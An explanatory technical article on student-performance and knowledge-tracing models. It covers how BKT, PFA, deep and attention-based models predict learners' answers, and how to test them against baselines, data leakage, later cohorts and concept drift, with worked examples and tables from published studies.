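# Fairness and generalisability of student-performance prediction models across cohorts, subjects and regions

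## What these models predict and how tutoring systems use the predictions

Student-performance models are statistical models that use data about a learner to predict how well that learner will do. Schools and universities run them on grades and enrolment records. Tutoring systems, which set a student exercises and react to each answer, run them on interaction data, meaning logs of answers, attempts, hints, timing and, lately, chat messages. For example, *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset from the maths platform ASSISTments, records the wording of each question a student tackled, the student's answer, whether it was correct, the hints taken, whether the student revealed the solution first, the skills involved and the time.

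Knowledge tracing (KT) means predicting whether a learner will answer the next question correctly from their answers so far. It helps a tutor with two repeated decisions, choosing the next task and choosing when to stop teaching a skill (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025, *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*). Score prediction estimates a result such as an exam mark or a semester's assignment average, and mostly helps a teacher decide whom to support. Dropout prediction estimates the probability that a learner will leave a course or a college, and usually helps an adviser decide whom to contact.

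Wrong predictions do different amounts of harm in the three cases. After a wrong knowledge-tracing (KT) prediction, the tutoring system assigns a few exercises the student doesn't need or skips a few they do, and the model partly corrects the error after the student's next answer. A wrong dropout prediction can go uncorrected for a whole semester.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing, step by step

Corbett and Anderson (1994) introduced the classic KT model, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), in *Knowledge tracing*. BKT handles one skill at a time. A skill, which research papers call a knowledge component, is the unit of content a tutor tracks, such as adding fractions. BKT assumes that a student either has mastered the skill or has not. Mastery can't be observed directly, so the model treats each answer as noisy evidence and uses it to update the probability of mastery, P(L).

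Four parameters describe each skill. The prior is the probability that a student has mastered it before any practice. The learning rate T is the probability of moving from non-mastery to mastery at each practice opportunity. The guess rate G is the chance of a correct answer without mastery, and the slip rate S is the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, give the updates:

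After a correct answer: P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

After a wrong answer: P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

Learning step, after either: new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

The numerator of each fraction is the chance that the student has mastered the skill and gives that answer. The denominator is the total chance of that answer, with or without mastery. To predict the next answer, the model adds the chance that the student has mastered the skill and doesn't slip to the chance that the student hasn't mastered it but guesses correctly: P(correct) = P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G.

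Suppose a student has a 0.3 prior probability of having mastered a skill, with a learning rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1. The probability that the student has mastered the skill and answers correctly is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that the student has not mastered it but guesses correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After a correct answer, the estimated probability of mastery therefore rises to 0.27/0.41, or 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.69. Two more correct answers raise it to 0.92 and then 0.98.

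| Answer | Mastery before | After the evidence | After the learning step | Predicted chance that the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2, correct | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3, correct | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

A wrong fourth answer would lower the mastery estimate to 0.89. The last column is easy to misread because mastery and the chance of a correct answer are different quantities. With a slip rate of 0.1, the predicted chance of a correct answer cannot exceed 0.9, however high the mastery estimate is.

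The result also depends heavily on the parameters. If the guess rate is raised to 0.5, as might suit true-or-false questions, the same three correct answers bring the mastery estimate only to 0.81. Software finds the parameter values that best fit the logs of earlier students. For a skill called "Polynomial Factors" in ASSISTments data from 2009–2010, Badrinath and colleagues obtained a prior of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26. A tutoring system then applies the fitted values to every new student, whether or not that student resembles the earlier ones.

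Standard BKT assumes that students never forget. Later versions add a fifth parameter for forgetting, as *StanBKT* (2026) does.

### Mastery thresholds

A tutoring system stops giving practice on a skill when the estimated probability of mastery reaches a set value, called the mastery threshold. The common threshold is 0.95, so the student in the table moves on after the third answer. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) lists others in use: 0.8, 0.9 and separate values for each topic. Some large platforms don't use a model. They count correct answers in a row, for example, and a single typo can break the streak.

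Zhang and colleagues also looked at how students performed after reaching the threshold, using 5,039 short lessons by 543 students on Rori, a maths tutor that runs over WhatsApp in seven African countries. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of at least 0.98 answered 83% of the next lesson's questions correctly, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. Most of that gap probably reflects who the students were, because it shrank to about four percentage points once the analysis allowed for differences between students and between problems.

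A tutoring system also needs a rule for choosing the next exercise. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) describes policies that pick the exercise predicted to give the student the highest average chance of solving the one after it. Others pick an exercise close to a set difficulty, such as one the student has an 80% chance of solving.

### AUC, calibration and mean absolute error

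AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Suppose a model predicted probabilities of a correct answer of 0.9 and 0.6 for two questions that a student got right, and 0.7 and 0.3 for two that the student got wrong. Of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the model ranks three correctly and one incorrectly (0.6 against 0.7), so its AUC is 0.75. The calculation for dropout is the same, with students who leave in place of right answers and students who stay in place of wrong ones.

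Halving all four predictions would leave their order and the AUC unchanged, but the highest would now be 0.45, so a tutor that ends practice at 0.95 would never stop. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted event happens, would reveal this problem. For example, of 100 answers to which a model gives a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and a tutor that relies on it will tend to end practice too early. With BKT, a tester can check the calibration of the predicted answers but cannot directly check that of the mastery estimate the threshold uses, because nobody observes mastery.

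Scores are numbers, so predicting them needs another measure, such as mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. If three students score 90, 80 and 40 and the model predicted 85, 80 and 60, the errors are 5, 0 and 20 points, and the mean is 8.3 points, most of it from the third student.

In *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026) predicted 175 assignment scores in a university course on a scale of 0 to 100. Their best model was off by 3.0 points on average, but by 7.3 points for the quarter of students with the lowest scores and 0.9 points for the next quarter.

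### Other model families and the inputs they need

Performance factors analysis (PFA) replaces the hidden state of mastery with two counts for each skill, the student's past successes s and past failures f. It computes z = β + γs + ρf and converts z to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). β reflects how easy the skill is at the start, and γ and ρ are the weights of a success and a failure. With β = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, three successes and one failure give z = 0.5 and a predicted chance of 0.62. When a question involves several skills, PFA adds up their terms, which standard BKT cannot do. PFA ignores order, so three failures followed by three successes count the same as the reverse. Like BKT, it needs a skill label on every question but does not need to know which question was asked.

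Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) uses a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence of answers one at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes a version whose input is the skill and whether the answer was correct, and whose output is one probability for each skill. Khalid and colleagues coded individual tasks instead. Their input has two slots for each task, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, so a task that was absent from training has no slot. DKT has no mastery estimate to compare with a threshold, so *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) uses the average predicted chance of success over a skill's questions instead.

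*Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing* (2016) describes a model (DKVMN) with a fixed "key" matrix that represents concepts and a changing "value" matrix that represents the student's state on each concept. The model compares a new exercise with every key, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weighted sum of the values to make its prediction. After the student answers, it updates the values. Because the keys are learned in training, the model can identify concepts from exercise identities without expert labels, but it only works on exercises that appeared in its training data.

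*A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on four maths skills and 4,743 students, computing AUC separately for the first answer on a skill, the second, and so on. On the first answer, BKT scored 0.48 and PFA 0.50, which is chance level, because neither has any history on the skill to tell students apart. The neural networks DKT and DKVMN, which carry over information from other skills, scored about 0.63. By the eighth answer the gap had almost closed, with BKT and PFA at 0.74 and the neural networks at 0.76. This fits the argument in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) that DKT's lead does not come from discovering new representations and that shallow models like BKT can perform just as well.

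Better prediction does not guarantee better decisions either. In a simulation by Khalid and colleagues, DKT predicted answers slightly more accurately than BKT (72% against 70%) but stopped teaching before mastery in 24% of runs. In most runs it never reached the stopping point, and the researchers ended them at 30 tasks. BKT mostly stopped after six to eight tasks, close to the best possible. The simulation covered only two skills and four tasks, so it is weak evidence about how DKT performs in classrooms. When 12 human teachers made the decisions, the number of tasks barely differed between models.

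Attention models do not keep a state that they update after each answer. Self-attentive knowledge tracing (SAKT) weights each past interaction by its relevance to the next exercise and predicts the answer from the weighted sum, so an answer about fractions from forty questions ago can directly affect the prediction. Attentive knowledge tracing (AKT) makes the weights fade with distance to imitate forgetting, and represents each question by its skill plus an adjustment for its difficulty. In *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing* (2020), the fading weights improved results by about 1% to 6% over other forms of attention, including SAKT's. AKT needs each question's identity as well as its skill, and *Attentive Q-Matrix Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2023) points out that it accepts only one skill per question.

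SAKT can take either skill labels or exercise identities as input. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) built both versions on ASSISTments-style logs with roughly 400 skills. The skill-label version had about 263,000 adjustable parameters and the exercise-identity version had 12.4 million, compared with 2,012 for BKT.

How well a model can transfer depends largely on its inputs. In their standard form, all of these models can make predictions for students who weren't in the training data, so a new cohort answering the same questions poses no format problem. New questions do pose one. A model that uses skill labels can handle them if someone labels them with the same skills, but a model that uses question identities has no information about questions missing from its training data. A new subject also brings new skills, so even a model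 that uses skill labels needs a workaround. For skills missing from the training data, Lee and colleagues gave BKT the average of the parameters it had learned for the others.

### Question text and tutor chats as inputs

Using a question's text can avoid the problem of relying on its identity, because a new question has text even if it was not in the training data. In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to read a student's history as text and complete it with "Correct" or "Incorrect". On 1.9 million answers from the maths platform Eedi, the model reached an AUC of 0.90 with the full question text, 0.85 with concept labels instead, and 0.77 with question identities alone, compared with 0.73 for DKT. It did as well on ten questions held out of training as on familiar ones, while the older models did worse on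 the held-out questions.

These are large gains from a single English-language maths dataset, and other attempts to add text have helped much less. When Norris and colleagues fed AKT a numerical summary of each question's text, its AUC did not improve. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, gave similar summaries to a small KT model, which predicted 72.8% of answers correctly, against 72.7% for SAKT without any text. They also tested general-purpose language models without further training, and none beat the 66.5% accuracy achieved by using each question's average success rate. These were small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It is still unclear whether text improves predictions for familiar questions, but it may be the only information a model has about new ones.

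Chats with a tutor need more preparation because they don't come with a list of right and wrong answers. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) treats each tutor turn that tests the student as a question and the reply as correct or incorrect. A language model estimates the student's ability θ and the difficulty d of the tutor's next question from the conversation. The predicted chance of a correct reply is 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − d))), where α sets how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. On a dataset in which GPT-3.5 played the students, the method reached an AUC of 0.77, against 0.63 for the best model without a language model. On chats between real students and tutors, which are the better basis for planning, it reached a modest 0.65, against 0.56.

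Dong and colleagues reduced each student's semester of conversations with a chatbot to 14 features, such as the number of prompts and the number of active days. The conversations came from *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) by McNichols, Ikram and Lan, and were recorded during a university course on artificial intelligence.

The tutor contributes half of the conversation in a tutoring chat, so chat data depend on the tutor's behaviour more than answer logs do. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, found that the tutor's strategy strongly indicates how the student does. A model trained on such chats may therefore have learned partly about the tutor, and a new version of the tutor could make its predictions less accurate even if the students stay the same.

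Many chat tutors have no separate student-performance model. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies. Of these, 20 had an explicit estimate of the learner's state, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Without such an estimate, a tester has no predicted probability to check and can only examine the tutor's behaviour.

### Working elsewhere and working for everyone

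Anyone testing a model before use needs to find out whether it works in a new setting, such as a later cohort or another subject, platform, institution or region, and whether it works equally well for all students. To check the first, they need to compare its performance where it was trained with its performance where it will be used. The second requires comparing its performance across groups of students in the same setting.

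A model can fail on fairness or generalisability alone. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.75 in its home district and 0.74 in a new one has transferred well on average, but it may still rank the answers of high-attaining students far better than those of low-attaining ones. Another model's AUC might drop to 0.60 for every group in the new district, making it equally accurate across groups but of little use to any of them.

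The same error can appear as a failure to generalise or as unfairness between groups. Suppose BKT has a learning rate of 0.1 for a skill, fitted to past students, but some new students learn at 0.05. The learning step then overestimates their progress, and the tutor tends to move them on too soon. If those students make up most of a new district, the model transfers poorly to that district. If they are a minority in every classroom, the error has little effect on average accuracy, and detecting it requires comparing groups.

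## Checking that interaction data improve on simple baselines

Before asking whether a model transfers, a tester should check that it beats a simple prediction in its original setting. If its errors there are no smaller than those from predicting the median score for every student, there is no gain to transfer. This check involves choosing baselines, limiting the model to information available at the time of prediction, tuning it without the test data, and calculating an uncertainty interval for the difference in error.

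### Choosing baselines

For scores, the simplest baselines predict the mean or the median of the training students' scores for every student. If three students score 90, 80 and 40, predicting the median of 80 for each gives a mean absolute error of 16.7 points, and predicting the mean of 70 gives 20. No constant has a lower mean absolute error than the median on the data it comes from, so a model can beat the mean baseline just by predicting values nearer the median.

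For outcomes with two values, such as dropout, the equivalent is to predict the more common one every time. Ikram and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict whether a tutoring dialogue would succeed. The model was right 79% of the time on MathDial, a dataset in which a language model plays the students, but they caution that this mostly reflects the model choosing the more common outcome. On AlgebraNation, a forum with real students where outcomes were more balanced, it reached 81%, compared with 78% for a small neural network that used only the types of help the tutors gave.

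The size of a gain also depends on the measure. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas, 2022) compared neural networks with simple baselines on seven datasets. On ASSISTments data from 2015, predicting "correct" every time was right 73.8% of the time, 1.3 percentage points below the best neural network. The gap in AUC was large, because a constant prediction scores 0.5 and every neural network scored at least 0.71. The networks usefully ranked answers by their probability of being correct, but that probability was seldom low enough for them to predict a wrong answer.

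A constant prediction is the easiest baseline to beat. Schools usually have earlier grades, and tutoring systems have each student's past answers and each question's success rate, so a new model should also beat predictions based on those. In *Back to the basics*, Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016) used item response theory, a long-established method of analysing tests. In its simplest form, it predicts an answer from the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. They estimated the difficulties from the training students' answers and held them fixed, then re-estimated each new student's ability after every answer. This model and two extensions of it matched or beat DKT on three datasets. Sarsa and colleagues, who did more tuning, found that neural networks beat a logistic regression on three of five real datasets, but the regression did better on a programming course,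 with an AUC of 0.843 against 0.827.

In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of interaction data contribute. Their boosted-tree model, trained on 2.6 million ASSISTments answers from 2012, reached an AUC of 0.777. They then removed one group of features at a time and retrained the model.

| Features removed | Loss of AUC, 2012 data | Loss of AUC, 2009 data |
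|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question and skill | 0.056 | 0.041 |
| Past correctness and amount of practice | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Response times | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Time since last practice | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Position in the sequence and session | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Removing a group of features can understate its value, because correlated features partly replace it. Even so, most of the predictive value seems to come from difficulty and past answers, which a simple baseline can use. A tester who is offered a model built on detailed timing data should therefore ask how much better it predicts than a model with only those two.

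A comparison of methods should also give each model the same information. When Padi and colleagues limited the boosted trees to the inputs DKT receives, the trees' AUC on the 2012 data fell to 0.697, close to DKT's 0.700. The trees' earlier lead had come from the extra features.

### Timing, tuning and intervals

The tester needs to know when the system records each input. The time a student takes over a question predicts whether the answer is right, but the system records both at the same moment, so the time can't be used to choose that question. When it was dropped, the AUC of Padi and colleagues' model fell by 0.006 on the 2012 data and 0.011 on the 2009 data. Semester totals have the same problem, since a count of a semester's chats includes those that took place after an early assignment was due.

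Tuning means choosing a model's settings, such as the number of trees. If a developer tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Nested cross-validation avoids this. The developer splits the students into, say, five parts and sets one aside, then splits the other four again to choose the settings. The model is refitted on all four parts and tested on the fifth, and the procedure repeats until each part has been set aside once. The baseline's median must also come from the training students only. All of a student's records should stay in the same part, or the model will be tested partly on students it was trained on.

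Published comparisons don't always use separate data to choose models and report results. Sarsa and colleagues tried between 72 and 240 variants of each neural network and chose the best by its average AUC over the same five folds used for the reported result. This probably favours the networks slightly over the baselines, which had far fewer variants.

The interval should describe the difference in error between the model and the baseline on the same students. One way to get it is a paired bootstrap. The analyst computes both errors for each student, draws a new sample of students with replacement, recalculates the average difference, and repeats the last two steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The analyst should resample students rather than answers, because answers from one student tend to be alike, and a thousand of them carry less information than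 a thousand answers from different students.

### Predicting scores from chats with an AI tutor

Dong and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the StudyChat conversations, which cover two semesters of one university course. The logs hold 16,851 exchanges, but these reduce to 203 records, one per student per semester. The sample for predicting scores is smaller still, because only 175 of those records have an assignment score.

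The researchers compared six models with the mean and median baselines, using nested cross-validation with five outer folds, repeated ten times. The best model, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had a mean absolute error of 3.023 points, against 3.138 for the median. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.245 points better than the median to 0.013 points worse, so the study does not establish a gain. Even a gain of 0.245 points would be small on a 100-point scale. Three of the six models had larger errors than the median.

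The interval is also a little too narrow because Dong and colleagues kept each model's predictions fixed when they resampled students. This leaves out the variation from retraining the model and from picking the best of six.

The 14 features summarised the whole semester, including chats that may have followed the assignments, which is an advantage they would lack in practice. They still gave no clear gain, which is discouraging for this set of features. It is weaker evidence about chats in general, because counts and ratios leave out what the students wrote and whether it was right.

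The results for exams were similar. The median baseline was off by 6.95 points on the combined exam score and the best model by 6.91. On the third exam, the median was more accurate than all three models reported, although the intervals again included zero. Exam scores left more room for improvement than assignment scores did, so limited room for improvement cannot fully explain why the models did not clearly improve on the median.

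### Errors by score quartile

Dong and colleagues also divided the 175 records into quarters by actual score and calculated the mean absolute error in each. Ridge regression, included below, is a linear model that keeps its weights small.

| Prediction | All students | Lowest quarter (up to 94.3) | Second (94.3–96.2) | Third (96.2–97.9) | Highest (above 97.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.44 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 2.41 | 3.97 |
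| Median | 3.14 | 8.07 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.55 |
| Ridge regression | 3.33 | 6.37 | 0.88 | 1.94 | 4.11 |
| Gradient boosting | 3.02 | 7.30 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 2.74 |

The lowest-scoring quarter contains 25.7% of the records but accounts for 62.1% of boosting's total error. The main cause is a ceiling effect, because 160 of the 175 students scored above 90 and the median was 96.2. On a 100-point scale, a student can score at most 3.8 points above that median but much further below it. Boosting's largest error was 41 points. The median baseline, which uses no chat data, has even more of its error in the lowest quarter, at about 66%.

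In the lowest quarter, boosting beats the median by 0.77 points (interval 0.46 to 1.09) but loses to the mean by 0.63 points (interval 0.29 to 0.94). The improvement over the median is therefore not enough to show that chat data help to predict the scores of struggling students.

The mean does better than the median in this quarter because it is about 1.4 points lower, at 94.8, and every student in the lowest quarter scored below both. Predicting the mean therefore reduces each student's error by about 1.4 points, which is the whole difference between 8.07 and 6.67. Predicting 94.3 for everyone would likewise give an error of about 6.2 points in this quarter, lower than any of the six models achieved. To show that chat data improve predictions for these students, a model would have to distinguish those who will score 92 from those who will score 70. Ridge regression had the lowest error of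 the six, but it beat the mean by only 0.30 points, and the interval for that difference included zero.

Teachers also could not use the lowest quarter as a risk group, because nobody knows who belongs to it until the scores come out. Grouping students by outcome makes even a good model look inaccurate for the lowest group. Suppose ten students each have an expected score of 95, the model predicts 95 for all of them, and their actual scores range from 88 to 100 by chance. The student who scores 88 falls in the lowest group with an error of 7 points, though no model could have predicted it. Groups based on earlier results avoid this problem.

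Dong and colleagues did not test past attainment as a baseline, which they name as an important gap. A teacher halfway through a semester already has several marks for each student, and those may predict the final average far better than a constant does. Even if predictions from chats had clearly beaten the median, it would therefore have remained unclear whether chats improve on predictions from marks alone. The StudyChat dataset paper included earlier assessment scores in its regressions, but it examined how well these fitted existing scores and did not test predictions for new students.

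The researchers also trained the models on one semester and tested them on the other. Boosting trained on the 65 autumn records had an error of 3.27 points on the 110 spring records, compared with 3.39 for the better constant, the mean. When trained on spring and tested on autumn, it had an error of 2.74, compared with 2.78 for the median. Boosting was slightly better in both directions, but these figures have no intervals because the researchers had not kept the individual predictions. Both semesters belong to the same course, so this is an easy test of transfer to a later cohort.

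### First answers and question types

An average gain can come from only some of a tutor's decisions. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they compared first and later answers in data from 2019 to 2024, repeating an analysis of 2009 ASSISTments data. The table gives the AUC of BKT and DKT at each step.

| Practice opportunity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
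| BKT | 0.482 | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.741 |
| DKT | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.745 | 0.760 |
| Difference | 0.153 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

DKT's lead shrinks by three quarters after a single answer. The earlier analysis found the same pattern, although the platform had since changed. In 2009, students moved on after three correct answers in a row, while the newer data include problem sets that students had to finish. DKT's early lead could matter in a course that gives each skill two or three questions, but it matters much less in a tutor that gives twenty.

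The study covers only the four most-practised skills and students with at least eight answers on a skill, so it does not show how the models perform for students who stop earlier. It also lacks a simple baseline that, like DKT, uses answers from other skills. The student's share of correct answers so far could serve as this baseline. On its own, it had an AUC of 0.674 over all answers in Padi and colleagues' 2009 data. Since their boosted trees matched DKT when both had the same information, such a baseline might greatly reduce DKT's lead on first answers.

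The type of question made a bigger difference than the choice of model.

| Question type | Answers | BKT | PFA | DKT | DKVMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 289,763 | 0.768 | 0.740 | 0.808 | 0.807 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 71,432 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.695 | 0.692 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | 36,790 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Put in order | 1,895 | 0.568 | 0.579 | 0.593 | 0.591 |

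DKT's AUC is 0.11 higher on fill-in-the-blank questions than on multiple-choice questions with one answer, but its lead over BKT is about 0.04 on both. There were only four ordering questions, too few to support much of a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that guessing makes multiple-choice answers harder to predict. A model's AUC can therefore drop in a new setting just because the new question bank has more multiple-choice items. Running the baseline on the same questions helps separate this effect from a failure of the model, because the extra multiple-choice items should lower the baseline's AUC too.

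### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain the answer it is supposed to predict. In knowledge tracing, the best-documented cause is the way log files store questions that involve several skills. Suppose a student correctly answers a question on fractions and percentages. Many files store this as two rows, one for each skill, both marked correct. A model that processes the rows in order receives "fractions, correct" and must then predict the result for percentages. Both rows record the same answer, so the model can always get the second one right by copying the first. In a real tutoring system, the model would have no row to copy because the student would not have answered yet. Standard BKT avoids the problem by handling each skill separately.

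This flaw affected the result that made deep knowledge tracing (DKT) famous. In 2015, DKT's developers reported a 25% gain in AUC over Bayesian knowledge tracing (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020, *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*). Wilson and colleagues found that about a quarter of the rows in the ASSISTments data were repeats, and that removing them eliminated DKT's reported gain.

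Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured the inflation directly in *pyKT*, testing up to ten neural networks on each of four datasets in two ways. In one, the networks predicted rows one by one, with access to earlier rows for the same question. In the other, they made predictions for all of a question's skills at once, without access to the student's answer.

| Dataset | Skills per question | DKT's AUC with leakage | DKT's AUC without leakage | Average inflation, all networks |
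|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 1.20 | 0.826 | 0.742 | 0.084 |
| Algebra 2005 | 1.36 | 0.922 | 0.815 | 0.131 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 1.01 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.001 |
| Eedi | 1.01 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.005 |

Leakage inflates scores substantially even when most questions have one skill, but hardly at all when nearly all of them do. When Liu and colleagues scored whole questions without leakage on ASSISTments 2009, the best network, AKT, led DKT by 0.031. The inflation on that dataset is more than twice as large. It also varies between models, so leakage can distort comparisons as well as raise every score. For example, the SAINT network gained 0.239 on the Algebra data.

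Removing leakage from the test does not correct a model that learned to copy answers during training. Badran and Preisach (2024), in *KTbench*, showed this by duplicating the skill labels of every question in ASSISTments 2009, which added no information. In a test without leakage, DKT's AUC fell from 0.697 to 0.633 and AKT's from 0.737 to 0.646, because both models had learned to copy a question's answer from its other rows and the test prevented this. When Badran and Preisach hid the answer on all of a question's rows except the last, replacing it with a neutral label, duplicating the skill labels no longer lowered either model's AUC. On Duolingo data, with 2.7 skill labels per question, the same change raised DKT's AUC from 0.654 to 0.884. A tester who sees a neural network do badly on questions with many skills should therefore check how it was trained before attributing the result to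 the students or the subject.

Features calculated from the logs can also leak the answer. Padi and colleagues used a student's accuracy over the last ten rows as an input. This feature alone reached an AUC of 0.965 on repeated rows, where those ten rows included the answer the model had to predict, compared with 0.674 on the first row for each question.

Calculating a question's difficulty from all students includes the test answers, but leaving out only each student's own answer can make things worse. Suppose 60 of 100 students answered a question correctly. The success rate among the other 99 is 59/99, or 0.596, for a student who was right, and 60/99, or 0.606, for one who was wrong, so a model can work out every answer in the training data from the difference. When Padi and colleagues calculated difficulty this way, their model learned the pattern, which did not hold for new students,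 and its test AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. They solved the problem by splitting the training rows into five groups and calculating each group's difficulties from the other four.

Some breaches of good practice matter much less. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares procedures with and without leakage on 2,047 datasets from many fields. Including test rows when rescaling inputs or filling in missing values raised AUC by less than 0.005. Ignoring time order raised it by an average of 0.023 where the data changed over time. A tester with limited time should first look for ways the answer itself can reach the model.

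Calculating the AUC of each input on its own is a quick way to find leaks. In Padi and colleagues' cleaned 2009 data, no single feature scored above 0.70, so one at 0.965 stood out. This check won't catch a neural network that copies from the previous row, because that leak is in the sequence of rows and not in any one feature. To catch it, the tester has to count how many rows share the same student and question attempt, and confirm that the model predicts all of them before it receives the answer to any.

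## Testing the model on later cohorts

A model that beats simple baselines without leakage still has to work for students who arrive after the training data end. How the tester splits the data determines whether a test covers those students.

### What each split estimates

A random split by answer puts some of each student's answers in the training data and the rest in the test data, so it estimates how well the model predicts for students it already has data on. A random split by student keeps each student's answers together, so it estimates performance on new students. But as Padi and colleagues point out, those students come from the same cohort, platform and period as the training students. A model can therefore do well on this test and still predict poorly for the following autumn's students.

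A forward-in-time split trains the model on data from before a cut-off date and tests it on later data, which matches how a school would use it. *CAPIRE* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, applies this split to entry cohorts. The researchers first trained on the 2004–2010 cohorts and tested on 2011–2012, then moved the cut-off forward two years at a time until they were training on 2004–2018 and testing on 2019. Five such tests are better than one because any single year may be unusual.

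Everything the model uses must date from before the cut-off, including question difficulties, tuned settings and outcomes. A college that waits three years before counting a student as a dropout won't know the outcomes of its 2010 entrants until 2013. It could not have used those outcomes to make predictions for the 2011 entrants, so the tester should leave them out of the training data. Knowledge tracing mostly avoids this delay because the tutoring system grades each answer immediately. But many students use a tutoring system for several years, so it helps to report results for new and returning students separately.

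### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Cohorts can differ in three ways, which affect a model differently. Call the model's inputs X and the outcome Y.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. For example, a new district joins a platform, and its students have practised less. The model receives more short practice histories, but students with any given history answer correctly as often as before.

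Label shift is a change in P(Y), the base rate, while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a college raises its fees and dropout doubles from 10% to 20%, but the students who leave have the same mix of grades and attendance as earlier leavers. The model ranks students as well as before, so its AUC doesn't change, but its predicted probabilities are now too low.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). Suppose students with three correct homework answers in a row used to get the next test question right 85% of the time, but now get it right only 70% of the time because some of them copy their homework. The inputs look the same as before, but the model's predictions for these students are now too high.

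A tester can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but needs outcomes from the new cohort to detect concept drift, which is usually the more serious problem. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, simulated 50 periods of data and trained a logistic regression on longer and longer histories. As they added older data, the model's AUC on the latest period stayed flat under covariate shift alone but eventually fell under concept drift, which they call concept shift.

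### The five-year ASSISTments study

Lee and colleagues tested how knowledge-tracing models perform over time, using logs from the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. The logs came from ASSISTments, according to a shorter report on the same work, *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* (Lee and Heffernan, 2025). The researchers excluded the summer months, questions a computer can't grade, and problem sets that teachers had assigned fewer than 100 times over the five years.

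The years ranged from 3.3 million to 69.8 million rows, so the researchers drew ten random samples of 50,000 assignment logs (each one student's work on one problem set) from every year to keep the amount of training data similar. They trained a model on each sample and tested it on the other nine from the same year, then on one sample from every later year. They repeated this for five model variants: BKT with forgetting, PFA, DKT, and SAKT with either skill labels or exercise identities as input.

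Every variant became less accurate with age. The reported loss in AUC was about 0.03 for BKT, 0.05 for PFA and 0.17 for item-level SAKT, the version that uses exercise identities. Lee and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each variant's results, which gives a starting AUC and a yearly loss. The last two columns below are derived from those lines.

| Model | AUC in the training year | Loss per year | After two years | After four years |
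|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| PFA | 0.729 | 0.015 | 0.699 | 0.669 |
| DKT | 0.743 | 0.020 | 0.704 | 0.664 |
| SAKT, skill labels | 0.879 | 0.028 | 0.823 | 0.767 |
| SAKT, exercise identities | 0.921 | 0.049 | 0.823 | 0.725 |

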